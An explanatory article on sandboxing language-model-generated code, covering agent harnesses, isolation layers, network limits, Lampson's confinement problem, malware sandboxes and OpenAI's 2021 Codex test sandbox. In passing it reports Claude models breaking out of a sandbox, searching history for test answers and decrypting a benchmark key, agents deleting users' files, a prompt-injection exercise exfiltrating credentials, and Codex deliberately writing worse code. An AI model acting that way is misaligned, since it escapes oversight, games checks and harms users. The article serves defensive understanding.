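# Sandboxing language models that write and run code

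## What it means to run code written by a language model

Sandboxing means running a program inside an environment, the sandbox, that limits what the program can read, change or contact. The host is the machine that the sandbox runs on, including its operating system and data. Security researchers and software companies have long used sandboxes for programs they do not trust. Since 2021, when OpenAI built one to test programs written by its Codex model, AI developers have also used them for code that language models write. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce more text, and a code model is a language model trained to write programs.

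A code model outputs text, which cannot affect a computer until something runs it. Even a command that would erase a disk does nothing while it is only text on a screen. The danger comes from the other software that runs the model's output, often before anyone has read it.

### The loop

That other software is the harness, which passes the model's output to tools and returns the results to the model. An agent is a model that works toward a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as a command line through the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these steps for the coding agent that OpenAI now offers under the old Codex name.

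Suppose a user asks the agent to clear out a project's temporary files. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the name of the current folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here it replies with a short structured text that names the shell tool, which runs commands, and gives a command to list the folder's contents. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model now replies with a script that deletes some of the listed files. The harness runs the script and appends its output. The loop ends when the model replies with a message for the user, such as a report that the files are gone. A single user request can take hundreds of rounds.

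Everything a command prints goes back into the prompt, so a file, web page or error message that the code reads can affect what the model writes next. This matters for security because a stranger's text that entered the prompt in round three may influence the script the model writes in round fifty.

The sandbox holds the code and the tools, while the model usually runs elsewhere. Its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are on its provider's servers, and Codex reaches them with a web request in each round of the loop. The address is a setting, so a user can point Codex at any server that offers the same interface. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has the same division. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request.

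*Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first put the harness, the session's log and the sandbox into one container, a group of processes with its own view of files and network. Code written by the model therefore ran in the same container as the session's access tokens. Anthropic's engineers later moved the harness out of the container. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, by sending it a name and an input, and gets back a string of text.

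If an operator cuts the sandbox off from the internet, the model still answers, because the harness carries the messages. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that Inspect's setting for turning off the network affects only processes inside the container. A web search tool that runs elsewhere can still reach the web. Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool, so third-party tools must enforce their own limits. A sandbox also doesn't keep files private from the model's provider. Whatever the agent reads goes into the prompt, which is sent to the provider with or without isolation, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*.

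### Where the harm comes from

The most ordinary source of harm is a bug. When UK AISI released its sandboxing tools in 2025, it named accidental damage to infrastructure as its main current concern, ahead of any deliberate attack by a model. People write faulty scripts too, but they usually look at a delete command before running it, while an agent's harness may run dozens of commands in the few minutes a user is away.

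Users are a second source of harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups careless and malicious users together because either can direct an agent to do damage. A malicious user might deliberately ask for something destructive, while a careless one might paste in a command without understanding it or tell the agent to skip a tiresome check.

Outsiders can also influence a model through prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of a README, the introductory file of a software project, that contains unusual instructions. Training has made these attacks harder. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 5–6% when the attacker could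 adapt over 100 attempts. The higher rate is more relevant because an attacker on the internet can generally keep trying.

The remaining source of risk, which is specific to AI, is that a model may do a harmless task in a harmful way. Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a job, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. They argue that better models do not simply reduce this risk, because they make fewer blunders but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Their evidence is a handful of anecdotes without rates, so it supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

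A developer can work on each of these causes separately, with better training, filters on incoming text, or prompts that ask the user for approval. The advantage of isolation is that the developer doesn't need to identify the cause. If a password never enters the sandbox, code in the sandbox cannot leak it, whatever caused the attempt.

### A clean-up script with a wrong path

The user who wanted the temporary files gone keeps the project in a folder inside their home folder, next to years of documents and photographs. The model writes a script to delete the project's temporary folder but mistakenly gives it the path to the home folder. Nobody intended harm, but without a sandbox the script runs with the user's rights and deletes everything it can in the home folder.

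Code written by a language model can delete a user's files by mistake. In December 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of the contents of a user's Mac. Its command named three project folders and then, by mistake, the home folder, according to a diagnosis reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models. In July 2026, several users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lost files in much the same way. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, as explaining that the model meant to set up a temporary directory but deleted the home folder by mistake, most commonly when the user had given Codex full access and turned the sandbox off. Developers also reported losing entire production databases, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*.

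A permission prompt can catch some of these. In its default mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a delete command aimed at the home folder. Anthropic calls this a permission gate, not a sandbox, and it works only if the software recognises such a command.

### The layers of isolation

The forms of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the code can access. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes. A program uses these by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel to do things like open or delete a file. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, a 2020 comparison, places the options on a spectrum by how much of the kernel's functionality moves from the host into the isolated environment. The ratings in the table come from Anthropic's guide, which does not rate separate hardware.

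| Layer | What answers the code's system calls | Strength, per Anthropic | Slowdown, per Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process restrictions | The host's kernel | Good | Very low |
| Container | The host's kernel | Depends on the setup | Low |
| gVisor | gVisor | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | The virtual machine's own kernel | Excellent if set up correctly | High |
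| Separate hardware | Another computer's kernel | – | – |

Process restrictions leave the program running on the host as an ordinary process, but the kernel blocks certain actions. Claude Code's sandbox for commands works this way, using bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a command can by default write only inside the current folder but can read nearly the whole computer, and any programs it starts inherit the same limits. The clean-up script therefore fails when it tries to delete the photographs, but it may still delete the project, because the project folder is inside the home folder and is one the script is allowed to write to.

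At this level, the code shares the kernel and most of the readable files with the host. The developers of gVisor, a rival approach discussed below, describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". Filters can restrict which system calls are permitted, but each program needs a different list, which is hard to write in advance for code that a model generates as it goes. A filter loose enough for any program leaves most of the kernel open.

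A container has its own file system, list of processes and network connections. The script therefore finds the container's home folder, which holds little and doesn't include the photographs, and which the operator will throw away afterwards. Any host folder that the operator has mounted, or made visible inside the container, is still exposed. An agent that edits a project often gets the project folder this way, and a wrong path that leads there destroys real files unless the operator mounted the folder read-only. Inspect blocks writable mounts of host folders in its Docker containers by default, partly because an agent could use one to alter the configuration of later tests.

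A container's security depends on its settings, which explains the rating in the table. An operator can remove its network access, limit its memory and number of processes, and block risky system calls. The default filter in Docker, the most familiar container software, blocks about 44 of these calls. Running the code under an account without administrator rights gives limited protection, since UK AISI warns that a capable model may gain those rights inside its container. All containers on a machine also share the host's kernel, and a single kernel bug can let code escape.

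gVisor, which comes from Google, deals with that last problem. It is container software that plays the part of the kernel for the program inside. When the program makes a system call, a component called the Sentry intercepts it and answers from its own code. If a program asks for its process number, for instance, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own and the host's kernel hears nothing of the matter. Some requests do need the host, such as reading a file from a mounted folder, and for these the Sentry makes a limited set of calls in its own name. gVisor's *Security Model* states the rule that no system call passes straight through. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code.

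How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. Anthropic puts the slowdown at roughly nothing for pure calculation, a factor of two for simple system calls, and a factor of 10 to 200 for programs that open and close files heavily. Software that relies on a kernel feature the Sentry lacks cannot use gVisor at all. gVisor is meant to stop code that attacks the kernel, so it adds no protection beyond the container's when the clean-up script has the wrong path. The script has permission to delete the file, so gVisor carries out the deletion, and if the file is in a writable mounted folder, it disappears from the host.

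A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own full kernel, separated from the host by a hypervisor, so a bug in that kernel does not directly expose the host. Virtual machines take extra memory and time to start, but engineers have reduced both. Amazon released Firecracker in 2018, after customers of its Lambda service asked for faster scaling than traditional virtual machines allowed, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. It is not entirely clear that a virtual machine isolates code better than gVisor. gVisor's introduction calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but its security documentation warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer, because the code that imitates disks and network cards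 also has bugs. Anthropic's guide takes the same view.

How well a separate kernel protects the user's files from the script depends on how the virtual machine shares folders with the host. Docker's *Isolation layers*, which describes its virtual machines for coding agents, gives three options. With no shared folder, the script can delete files only inside the virtual machine. With a directly mounted folder there is, in Docker's words, "no boundary between the agent's edits and your host filesystem", and deletions appear on the host at once. The run command mounts the current folder if the user names none, so a user who starts it from the home folder would share the home folder. In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy and the original is read-only, so the script can ruin only the copy, which the user can discard. Clone mode doesn't keep the files secret, however, since the agent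 can still read every file in the original, including any that hold passwords.

Virtual machines on one computer share its processor. Code can sometimes infer another program's data from the way a shared processor behaves, which is called a side channel, and gVisor's documentation mentions one flaw that let a virtual machine attack its neighbour on the same processor core. Using a physical machine that runs nothing else avoids this risk but takes up a whole computer. Renting a virtual machine in a data centre puts the user's laptop out of the code's reach, but strangers' programs may be running on the same chip. In both cases the clean-up script finds only the files the user sent over, so the photographs at home are safe. But the remote machine can have a network connection and the keys to the user's accounts, and a script with permission to delete files in a cloud storage account can do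 so from anywhere.

### Network limits and withheld credentials

Running code in a kernel, even a remote one, does not determine which outside systems the code may contact or on whose behalf it may act. UK AISI's protocol therefore classifies isolation separately for the tools a model may use, the host and the network.

Egress control restricts which outside systems a sandbox may contact. Typically, all traffic has to go through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that refuses any destination not on an allowlist. Codex runs with network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to its *Running Codex safely*. Code can still send any data it can read to any site on the allowlist. If the contents are encrypted and the proxy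 can read only the site's name, it cannot distinguish a software download from a leak.

Another protection is to withhold credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act on an account. The harness or a proxy can keep a credential outside the sandbox and attach it to approved requests, so that the code never has a copy to steal. The code can still use the credential, however. By default, Docker's virtual machines let programs inside them ask a service on the host to sign in with the user's private keys. The keys stay on the host, but a faulty or hostile program can get things signed with them during the session. Engineers therefore also limit what each credential permits. OpenAI tells developers to give the machine that runs an agent's code a key that can only connect it to the service.

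A sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. Suppose the clean-up script, with the same wrong path, also uploads a backup of the folder to an outside storage service before deleting anything. File limits commonly restrict writing but not reading. With only this kind of limit, the kernel blocks the deletion of the photographs, but the script still copies the user's private files to someone else's server. With only network limits, the upload fails, but the script goes on to delete the originals unless it stops at the error.

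Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how an agent under an attacker's influence can do harm if either network or file limits are missing. Without network limits, the agent can send out the keys to the user's other machines. Without file limits, it can gain the network access it was denied by changing files on the host that other programs later read outside the sandbox, with full access.

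During an internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that read like routine instructions. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The instruction came from the user, so the model's training and the filters for suspicious text had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented this, with file boundaries that keep the credentials out of reach and egress control that blocks the transfer.

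## Before 2021: malware sandboxes and how the task differs

In Anthropic's exercise, the agent needed access to the employee's machine to do its job, and it used that access to send the employee's credentials elsewhere. Computer scientists have studied this kind of leak since at least 1973, when Butler Lampson published a note about it.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) concerns a customer who runs someone else's program, which Lampson calls the service. Suppose the service calculates income tax. Lampson considered the problem of keeping it away from the customer's other files solved. But the service needs the customer's income figures to do the calculation, and its owner may want those figures too. The confinement problem is how to guarantee that the service passes them to nobody except the customer.

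A service can also harm the customer by calculating the tax incorrectly. Lampson knew of no general technical remedy for this short of certifying the program. But the customer can at least use wrong answers as evidence for a complaint, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

Lampson collected examples of leaks and sorted the channels they use into three categories. Storage channels are files and other records that the service can write and an outside program can read. The service might save the figures in its owner's folder, or in a temporary file that the owner reads before the system deletes it. Some storage is hard to recognise, such as a file lock. If a system doesn't let two programs open the same file at once, a program that is refused access can learn that another one has the file open, so the lock stores one bit of information.

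Legitimate channels carry information that the service is supposed to send, such as the bill. The owner has to receive a copy, and an untrustworthy service can encode information about the customer in it. Strict rules on the bill's format reduce the leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits. Lampson thought that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all". Lampson's example is the load on the computer. A program that alternates between calculating and reading from disk makes other programs run faster and slower, and one of them can decode a message from the pattern. The channel is slow and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that information theory provides ways to send a message through it reliably unless the program's effect on performance is exactly zero. At one bit a minute, a 256-bit encryption key would leak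 in a little over four hours.

So weakening a covert channel only slows the leak. To stop it, designers have to find every channel and block each one completely. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would do this, but Lampson considered that rule impractical because it would forbid even ordinary requests to the operating system. He proposed instead that a confined program may call only programs that the customer trusts or that are also confined. The operating system must be trusted, so its designers have to list every channel that runs through it. Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity.

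To block a known channel, he would let the customer decide what goes into it. The customer calculates the bill from published specifications, and the operating system holds the program to an agreed load by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk reads. Because this can add a lot of overhead, he also suggested a lighter option for customers who will accept some leakage: limiting how much information a covert channel can carry.

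Designers still slow down covert channels that they cannot eliminate. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, groups outside requests into fixed time windows and pads outputs to standard sizes so that the remaining channels are slow enough to monitor.

In 1973, Lampson argued that a trustworthy operating system was possible, assuming his handful of examples covered every kind of channel. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), which extends Lampson's problem to AI agents, presents him as less hopeful than he was, suspecting that guaranteed confinement may be routinely impossible.

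Agents differ from the service Lampson describes in other ways. His service is a fixed program whose owner wants the data. An agent writes its programs as it goes, and the person after the data may be a stranger who planted an instruction in a README. Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only trusted or confined programs is also easy to break by accident. A Codex agent, for example, may call a third-party tool that runs outside the sandbox and that nobody has vetted or confined.

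### Running malware in order to watch it

Lampson wanted to stop a program from misbehaving, whereas people who analyse malware, or malicious software, want it to misbehave where they can watch. Antivirus companies need to know what a suspicious file does before they can write a rule to detect it, and the files arrive faster than analysts can read them. *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012) reports that in 2008 Symantec received an average of 4,300 new samples a day and McAfee 12,300. Malware authors also tend to scramble their programs, which unscramble themselves only when they run, so running such a file is often quicker than deciphering it.

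*Toward Automated Dynamic Malware Analysis Using CWSandbox* (Willems, Holz and Freiling, 2007) presented a tool that does this automatically. According to Egele and colleagues, CWSandbox loads the suspicious program into Windows in a paused state and rewrites the beginning of each Windows function that the program might call. When the resumed program tries to open a file, for example, CWSandbox's monitoring code runs first, records the request, and then lets the real function run. CWSandbox monitors any programs that the suspicious program starts in the same way. At the end, it reports the files, settings and network connections that the suspicious program used.

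This monitoring records what the specimen does without preventing it. The protection comes from running the specimen on a disposable machine. Cuckoo, a free tool that began as a Google Summer of Code project in 2010, starts a fresh virtual machine for every analysis. According to Cuckoo Sandbox's *What is Cuckoo?*, Cuckoo records calls to Windows functions, any files that the specimen creates, deletes or downloads, its network traffic, the contents of memory and screenshots of the desktop.

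Analysts need a clean machine for each specimen because they can compare results only if the specimens ran under the same conditions. Most virtual machine software can save a snapshot of a machine's disk, memory and processor state. The software stores changes made during a run separately, so the analyst can restore the clean machine by discarding them. Resetting takes time. One system that Egele and colleagues mention ran each specimen for 30 seconds and handled at most 250 a day. At that rate, the runs took about two hours of each day, and resetting machines and other chores took the other 22.

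Willems and colleagues reported that two minutes per specimen gave the most accurate results, since that was long enough for malware to copy itself, start new processes or connect to a server. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues point out in *Does Every Second Count?* (2021) that Willems's team never said what experiments supported this figure. When Küchler's team ran 100,000 samples, 98% of the code they saw execute had appeared within the first two minutes. To learn how long companies run a file, they also sent out a harmless program that reported back. Of the 32 sandboxes that ran it, 23 ran it only once, for between 30 seconds and four minutes.

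Two minutes may be too short to study what malware does on a network. In 2011, Christian Rossow and others ran samples for up to an hour and saw only 23.6% of the communication endpoints in the first five minutes. Küchler and colleagues contrast this result with the two-minute figure from CWSandbox.

### Malware and the internet

Much malware does little without internet access. A bot, for instance, runs on commands from a remote controller, and if none arrive, the analyst has nothing to record. With full access, it may send spam or attack other people's computers. Egele and colleagues describe two compromises. The analyst can simulate the network, using their own servers to answer every request. Nothing gets out, but a bot that needs commands from its controller will probably stay idle. The analyst can also connect the malware to the real internet and block or slow the harmful traffic.

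In *GQ* (2011), Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues described a filtering system they had run for six years. They first block all outside contact and send the malware's traffic to their own server, which accepts anything and gives no meaningful reply. From this traffic they work out which messages fetch instructions, then allow only those, as narrowly as they can, and run the malware again. After several rounds, the bot receives commands from its real controller, while its attacks never leave the laboratory.

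The method caught things nobody had predicted. In June 2008 the team was studying relay bots from the Storm network, which articles at the time often described as doing no harm themselves, when someone tried to use the laboratory's bots to plant malicious code in web pages. The traffic went to the team's own server, but a looser filter based on those articles would have let the attack through.

A year later, the team let bots of the Waledac family send a single test message to a real mail server at Google, because the bots stopped working when they connected to an imitation one. Google recognised the bots' greeting and reported the laboratory's addresses to blocklist operators. The team then stopped allowing even harmless test messages.

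GQ has a narrow threat model (a statement of what a system protects, from whom, and what the attacker can do). Kreibich and colleagues assume that malware cannot break out of its virtual machine, so they let it corrupt everything inside and focus on the network. On that basis, they say that if they can distinguish a specimen's attacks from the messages that carry its orders, they can guarantee that it harms no one else, although the filter may sometimes stop it from working.

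Many other researchers either took fewer precautions or didn't write them down. Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2012), in *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, reviewed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware. Containment was relevant to 28 of these, and 71% of those did not mention any. The reviewers judged only what had been published, so some of the teams that mentioned no containment may well have had filters. Rossow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on GQ, advise researchers to consider giving malware internet access for realism. They say a laboratory should at least redirect spam and infection attempts and suppress floods of traffic aimed at other machines.

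Real network access can also prevent researchers from repeating a result, because the servers a specimen depends on can change between runs and the sandbox has no control over them. *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems*, by Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti, describes this dependence as an unsolved problem.

Some malware also looks for signs of a virtual machine or monitoring software, and if it finds any, it stops or does only harmless things. Other malware waits for a certain date or for a person to type. Analysts respond by making the machine look ordinary. Cuckoo's guide to sandboxing suggests leaving browsing history, documents and images in the virtual machine, which also gives file-stealing malware something to steal. Kreibich and colleagues kept a set of physical computers for samples that would not run in virtual machines, and could restore one to a clean state in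 about six minutes. Language models also sometimes treat a task as a possible test, although nobody programmed them to check for one.

### The two tasks compared

Both malware analysts and developers who use code models run code that they do not fully trust, but they want different things from it.

| | Malware specimen | Programs from a code model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presumed intent | Hostile | Helpful, but prone to mistakes and open to manipulation |
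| Purpose of the run | To learn what the program does | To get a task done |
| Length of run | Usually minutes, sometimes weeks | Often seconds per command, sometimes hours per task |
| Tools and network | Imitations often suffice | Real tools, packages and documentation |
| Number of runs | Often one per specimen | Up to dozens a minute from the same model |
| Adapts to feedback | Only in ways its author planned | The model reads each result and writes something new |
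| What happens to the output | Analysts study the record and discard the specimen | People keep the code and use it |

Malware analysts presume that a program is hostile, so they give it nothing of value, and the documents in a Cuckoo machine are bait. A developer gives an agent the real project, and often some real passwords, because the agent is supposed to help. *AgentBay* (2025), which describes a sandbox for agents, lists mostly accidents as reasons to isolate a coding agent, including bugs, endless loops and wasted memory alongside harmful commands. A malware analyst treats an attempt to contact an unknown server as evidence of what the specimen does, but an agent that makes the same attempt is probably looking for documentation.

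How much it matters if a sandbox stops a program from working depends on why the program is being run. Lampson did not require that a program that works unconfined also work in confinement, and a malware laboratory can also accept a specimen that stops running. But an agent that cannot finish its task is useless to the person who started it. If a sandbox gets in the way too often, users have a reason to turn it off, and the people who lost their home folders to GPT-5.6 had most commonly turned theirs off.

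The two tasks differ less clearly in length, since GQ's operators ran some bots for weeks. The bigger difference is what builds up on the machine. If a spambot in GQ is inactive for half an hour, the system can wipe its machine and infect it again without losing anything. Wiping an agent's machine after three hours loses three hours of work, unless someone has copied it out. But by then the machine may also contain a lot of text and code from strangers, which is a reason to wipe it.

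Agents need real tools, which makes their network access harder to restrict. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for code that agents run, has to let agents reach model providers, documentation servers and package registries (public collections of ready-made code) while blocking transfers to an attacker's server. An imitation mail server is enough for many spambots, but a program that passes its tests with imitation packages may fail with the real ones. GQ's method of repeated trials is also poorly suited to agents. Kreibich and colleagues could run the same bot until they knew which connections it needed, but an agent's next command does not exist until the model writes it, so *Sandlock* lets the host tighten the rules while the code is running.

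Security companies process hundreds of thousands of malware samples a day, but those samples are different programs by different authors. A coding agent may run dozens of commands a minute, and all the users of a product may share one model with the same tendencies. If one command in a million does harm that the sandbox fails to stop, a single agent running 30 commands a minute would cause such harm on average once every 23 days of continuous work, and a thousand agents would cause it about once every 33 minutes.

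The most important difference for security is that an agent can adapt when something fails. Malware can react to its surroundings, as the Waledac bots did when the mail server looked wrong, but someone wrote those reactions in advance. If they fail, the malware can't try anything else until its author releases a new version or its controller sends new orders. An agent receives the error message in its next prompt and may try another approach within seconds. Users usually want this, but a missing package and a security rule both reach the model as error text, so it may try to work around the rule as it would the missing package. Developers have since also trained models inside sandboxes, so behavior that was rewarded in one run can persist into later ones.

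A sandbox helps least with the output. A malware analyst keeps a report and discards the specimen, but a developer takes the agent's program out of the sandbox and may install it on a company's servers, where it has whatever rights the company gives it. In Lampson's terms, the program leaves through a legitimate channel, and closing that channel would make the agent pointless. His remark that bad work leaves evidence is also less reassuring for software, because a flaw can go unnoticed for months.

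### The case that the problem is not new

Computers routinely run strangers' code safely. Cloud hosts rent machines to customers they have never met, and browsers run scripts from nearly every page they open. Programming-contest websites compile and run entries from thousands of people, some of whom want to cheat. Build services, which assemble and test software automatically, execute whatever commands a project's files contain. A security engineer could fairly describe sandboxing code models as another case of the same job.

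The tools support this view. Amazon made Firecracker to run its cloud customers' programs, and the kernel treats system calls the same way whether a person or a model wrote the program. Disposable virtual machines are ordinary products too. *Playing in the (Windows) Sandbox* (Ilgayev, 2021) describes one built into the professional editions of Windows 10 that starts clean on each run and keeps nothing afterwards. Lampson wrote in 1973 that engineers already knew how to run an untrustworthy program safely, apart from the leaks his note addresses.

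Comparing code models to malware analysis also makes them look more unusual than they are. Cloud customers use real tools and the real internet, and their programs can run for months. Contest websites tell entrants that a program failed and let them try again. Build services download real packages and produce software that people use. Each row of the table therefore has a precedent in ordinary computing. A developer who ignored these precedents and designed a new kind of isolation from scratch would probably do worse.

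A remaining difference between cloud hosting and agent sandboxing is whose property is inside the sandbox. A cloud host protects itself from its customers and its customers from one another, so its isolation has still worked if a customer's program deletes that customer's own files. An agent works on its user's files with the user's permission. When the clean-up script deleted the photographs, no outsider was involved and nothing escaped the sandbox. An agent's sandbox therefore has to separate the files a task needs from the user's other files, and that boundary changes with every task.

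Browsers come closest to this situation because they hold a user's logins while running other people's scripts. Browsers keep each website's data separate, but an agent's prompt mixes the user's files with web pages and error messages, and the model may act on any of it. *Sandlock* attributes a growing class of agent failures to such untrusted data rather than untrusted code. These failures can happen even when the user trusts every program on the machine.

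The occupant's ability to adapt also remains a difference despite the objection, but a smaller one, because human attackers adapt too and cloud hosts face plenty of them. Still, a host can close an attacker's account, and honest customers seldom attack it during ordinary work. An agent may look for a way around a restriction even when an honest user has given it a harmless task. Anthropic's anecdotes about Claude show that this happens but not how often, so it is hard to say how much extra protection the possibility justifies.

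The difference in what happens to the output is weaker still. People wrote faulty and malicious programs long before language models did, and companies already use reviews and tests to catch them. Agents mostly add volume, so a reviewer who could read everything a colleague wrote in a week may not be able to read what an agent writes in an afternoon. The sandbox doesn't affect whether anyone tries to read it.

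## 2021–2022: running Codex's programs against unit tests

In 2021 OpenAI tested Codex by running the programs it wrote on inputs with known answers, as programming-contest websites do with entries. Codex was then a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public Python code from the code-sharing website GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) describes the model, the test and the sandbox OpenAI built for the test. This early Codex read the beginning of a function and wrote the rest. It was not an agent, and it never received the results of running its programs.

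### Why OpenAI had to run the programs

Researchers had mostly graded generated code by comparing it with a reference solution, often using BLEU, a score for how closely two texts match. This is safe because the code never runs. But a correct program can look nothing like the reference, and a program that differs from it by one character can fail. When Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU scores for Codex's programs, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect ones often scored higher.

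One could also check a program without running it, by proving mathematically that it meets its specification. But such a proof needs a precise specification, and Codex worked from ordinary English. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) add in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* that Python and the other main languages Codex wrote are poorly suited to these proofs.

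Unit tests are short checks that call a function with chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. For a function that should return the largest number in a list, a test might supply 3, 9 and 4 and check for 9. A test has to run the function to get its answer, so anything else the function does, such as deleting a file, happens too.

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, to test Codex's programs. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex was trained on code from GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems. Each problem has the first line of a function, an English description, a correct solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests.

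Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k programs for a problem passes all its tests. Generating only k programs would give a noisy estimate, so they generated n = 200 per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k programs contains only failures. If 10 of the 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 41%. The final score is the average over all problems.

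The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and about 70% with 100 attempts. This improvement gave researchers a reason to run even more untrusted code.

### OpenAI's sandbox

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting the programs: public code has unknown intent, and generated code is often incorrect. They note that GitHub contains malicious programs that alter the machines they run on. OpenAI ran public code as well as training on it. The team made about 40,000 extra training problems by following the build and test commands of open-source projects and recording each function's inputs and outputs. It ran the projects' tests in the sandbox because it did not trust the code.

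The second reason is that even the largest model's programs failed the tests about seven times in ten on a single attempt. Most of the failing programs would only return a wrong answer or crash, but nobody could tell in advance which ones might do something worse.

The sandbox was meant to prevent programs from modifying a host or network, gaining persistence on it, accessing its sensitive resources, or exfiltrating data from it. Persistence means leaving something behind that keeps running, or starts again, after the test is over. Exfiltration is sending data out, the leak that worried Lampson. A program can do one of these things without doing the others. A faulty function that overwrites a system file modifies the host but steals nothing. A stranger's test script that reads a password has accessed a sensitive resource, even if it never sends the password anywhere.

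OpenAI trained its models on cloud machines using Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many computers. The team wanted a sandbox that worked with this setup but made up for its weaknesses. Ordinary Docker containers worked with it, but they can share the host's resources, so a malicious container might compromise the host. The team therefore chose gVisor, which handles most system calls itself, as the main protection for the host.

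Chen and colleagues do not explain why they preferred gVisor to virtual machines. One likely reason is that gVisor runs containers, so it required fewer changes to a system built around them. It also suited the work because it barely slows computation, which is all that most HumanEval functions do.

To protect other machines on the network, the team added firewall rules that blocked all connections into and out of the sandbox except those needed to control the experiment. The rules used eBPF, a Linux feature that lets engineers load small programs into the kernel, in this case to filter traffic. Blocking outbound connections stops a program from sending data away or attacking a neighbouring machine, while blocking inbound connections stops an outsider from sending commands to a program that is waiting for them.

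So strict a firewall was practical because a function that sorts a list, unlike a later agent, needs nothing from the internet.

### The threat model

These goals and tools imply a threat model in which the sandbox protects the host, nearby machines and services, and the data on all of them from a program that may be hostile or merely faulty and may run any code. But a HumanEval program gets only one short run. If the firewall blocks a connection, Codex does not receive the error, so it cannot write a second program to get around the block. The designers also had to trust gVisor, the firewall and the connection that controlled the experiment.

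OpenAI had little reason in 2021 to expect a skilled attack from Codex. When Khlaaf and colleagues tested the model, it struggled to track four or more related variables and could not design a program that spanned several modules. Chen and colleagues judged that it did not materially help people develop malware. A competent attack was therefore more likely to come from a hostile project downloaded from GitHub than from anything Codex wrote.

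OpenAI described the danger more directly in a comment in the testing code it released. It wrote that model-written code is highly unlikely to do anything overtly malicious in response to these tests, but may act destructively because the model lacks capability or alignment. A model that lacks capability makes ordinary mistakes, while one that lacks alignment could do what the user wants but does something else.

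*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports an alignment experiment in which Codex wrote worse code than it could when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap grew with model size. The team thought this unlikely to cause significant harm with the models of the time but expected it to become more dangerous as models improved. They imagined a highly capable model, trained to win users' approval, writing code that looks good even to a careful reader but does something harmful. A sandbox used for testing would not contain such a program once someone ran it elsewhere.

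### How the number of runs changes the risk

With 200 programs for each of 164 problems, testing one model takes 32,800 runs. If each run independently has a chance p of doing something harmful, the chance that at least one of n runs is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Nobody has published a measured value of p for Codex, so the two rates in this table are illustrative.

| Programs run | Number of runs | Chance of harm if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of harm if p is 1 in a million |
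| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model on HumanEval | 32,800 | About 96% | About 3% |
| All 13 models in the paper's comparison | 426,400 | Almost 100% | About 35% |
| One check of the extra training problems | About 5 million | Almost 100% | Over 99% |

The last row comes from how OpenAI filtered its roughly 50,000 training problems, 10,000 of which came from contest and interview-practice websites. To remove problems that were ambiguous or too hard, the team had Codex write 100 programs for each, or about 5 million in all, and discarded any problem that none of its programs solved. They repeated this check several times to find problems that gave different results on different runs. So a developer might accept a one-in-a-million risk for a single benchmark but not for the rest of the project.

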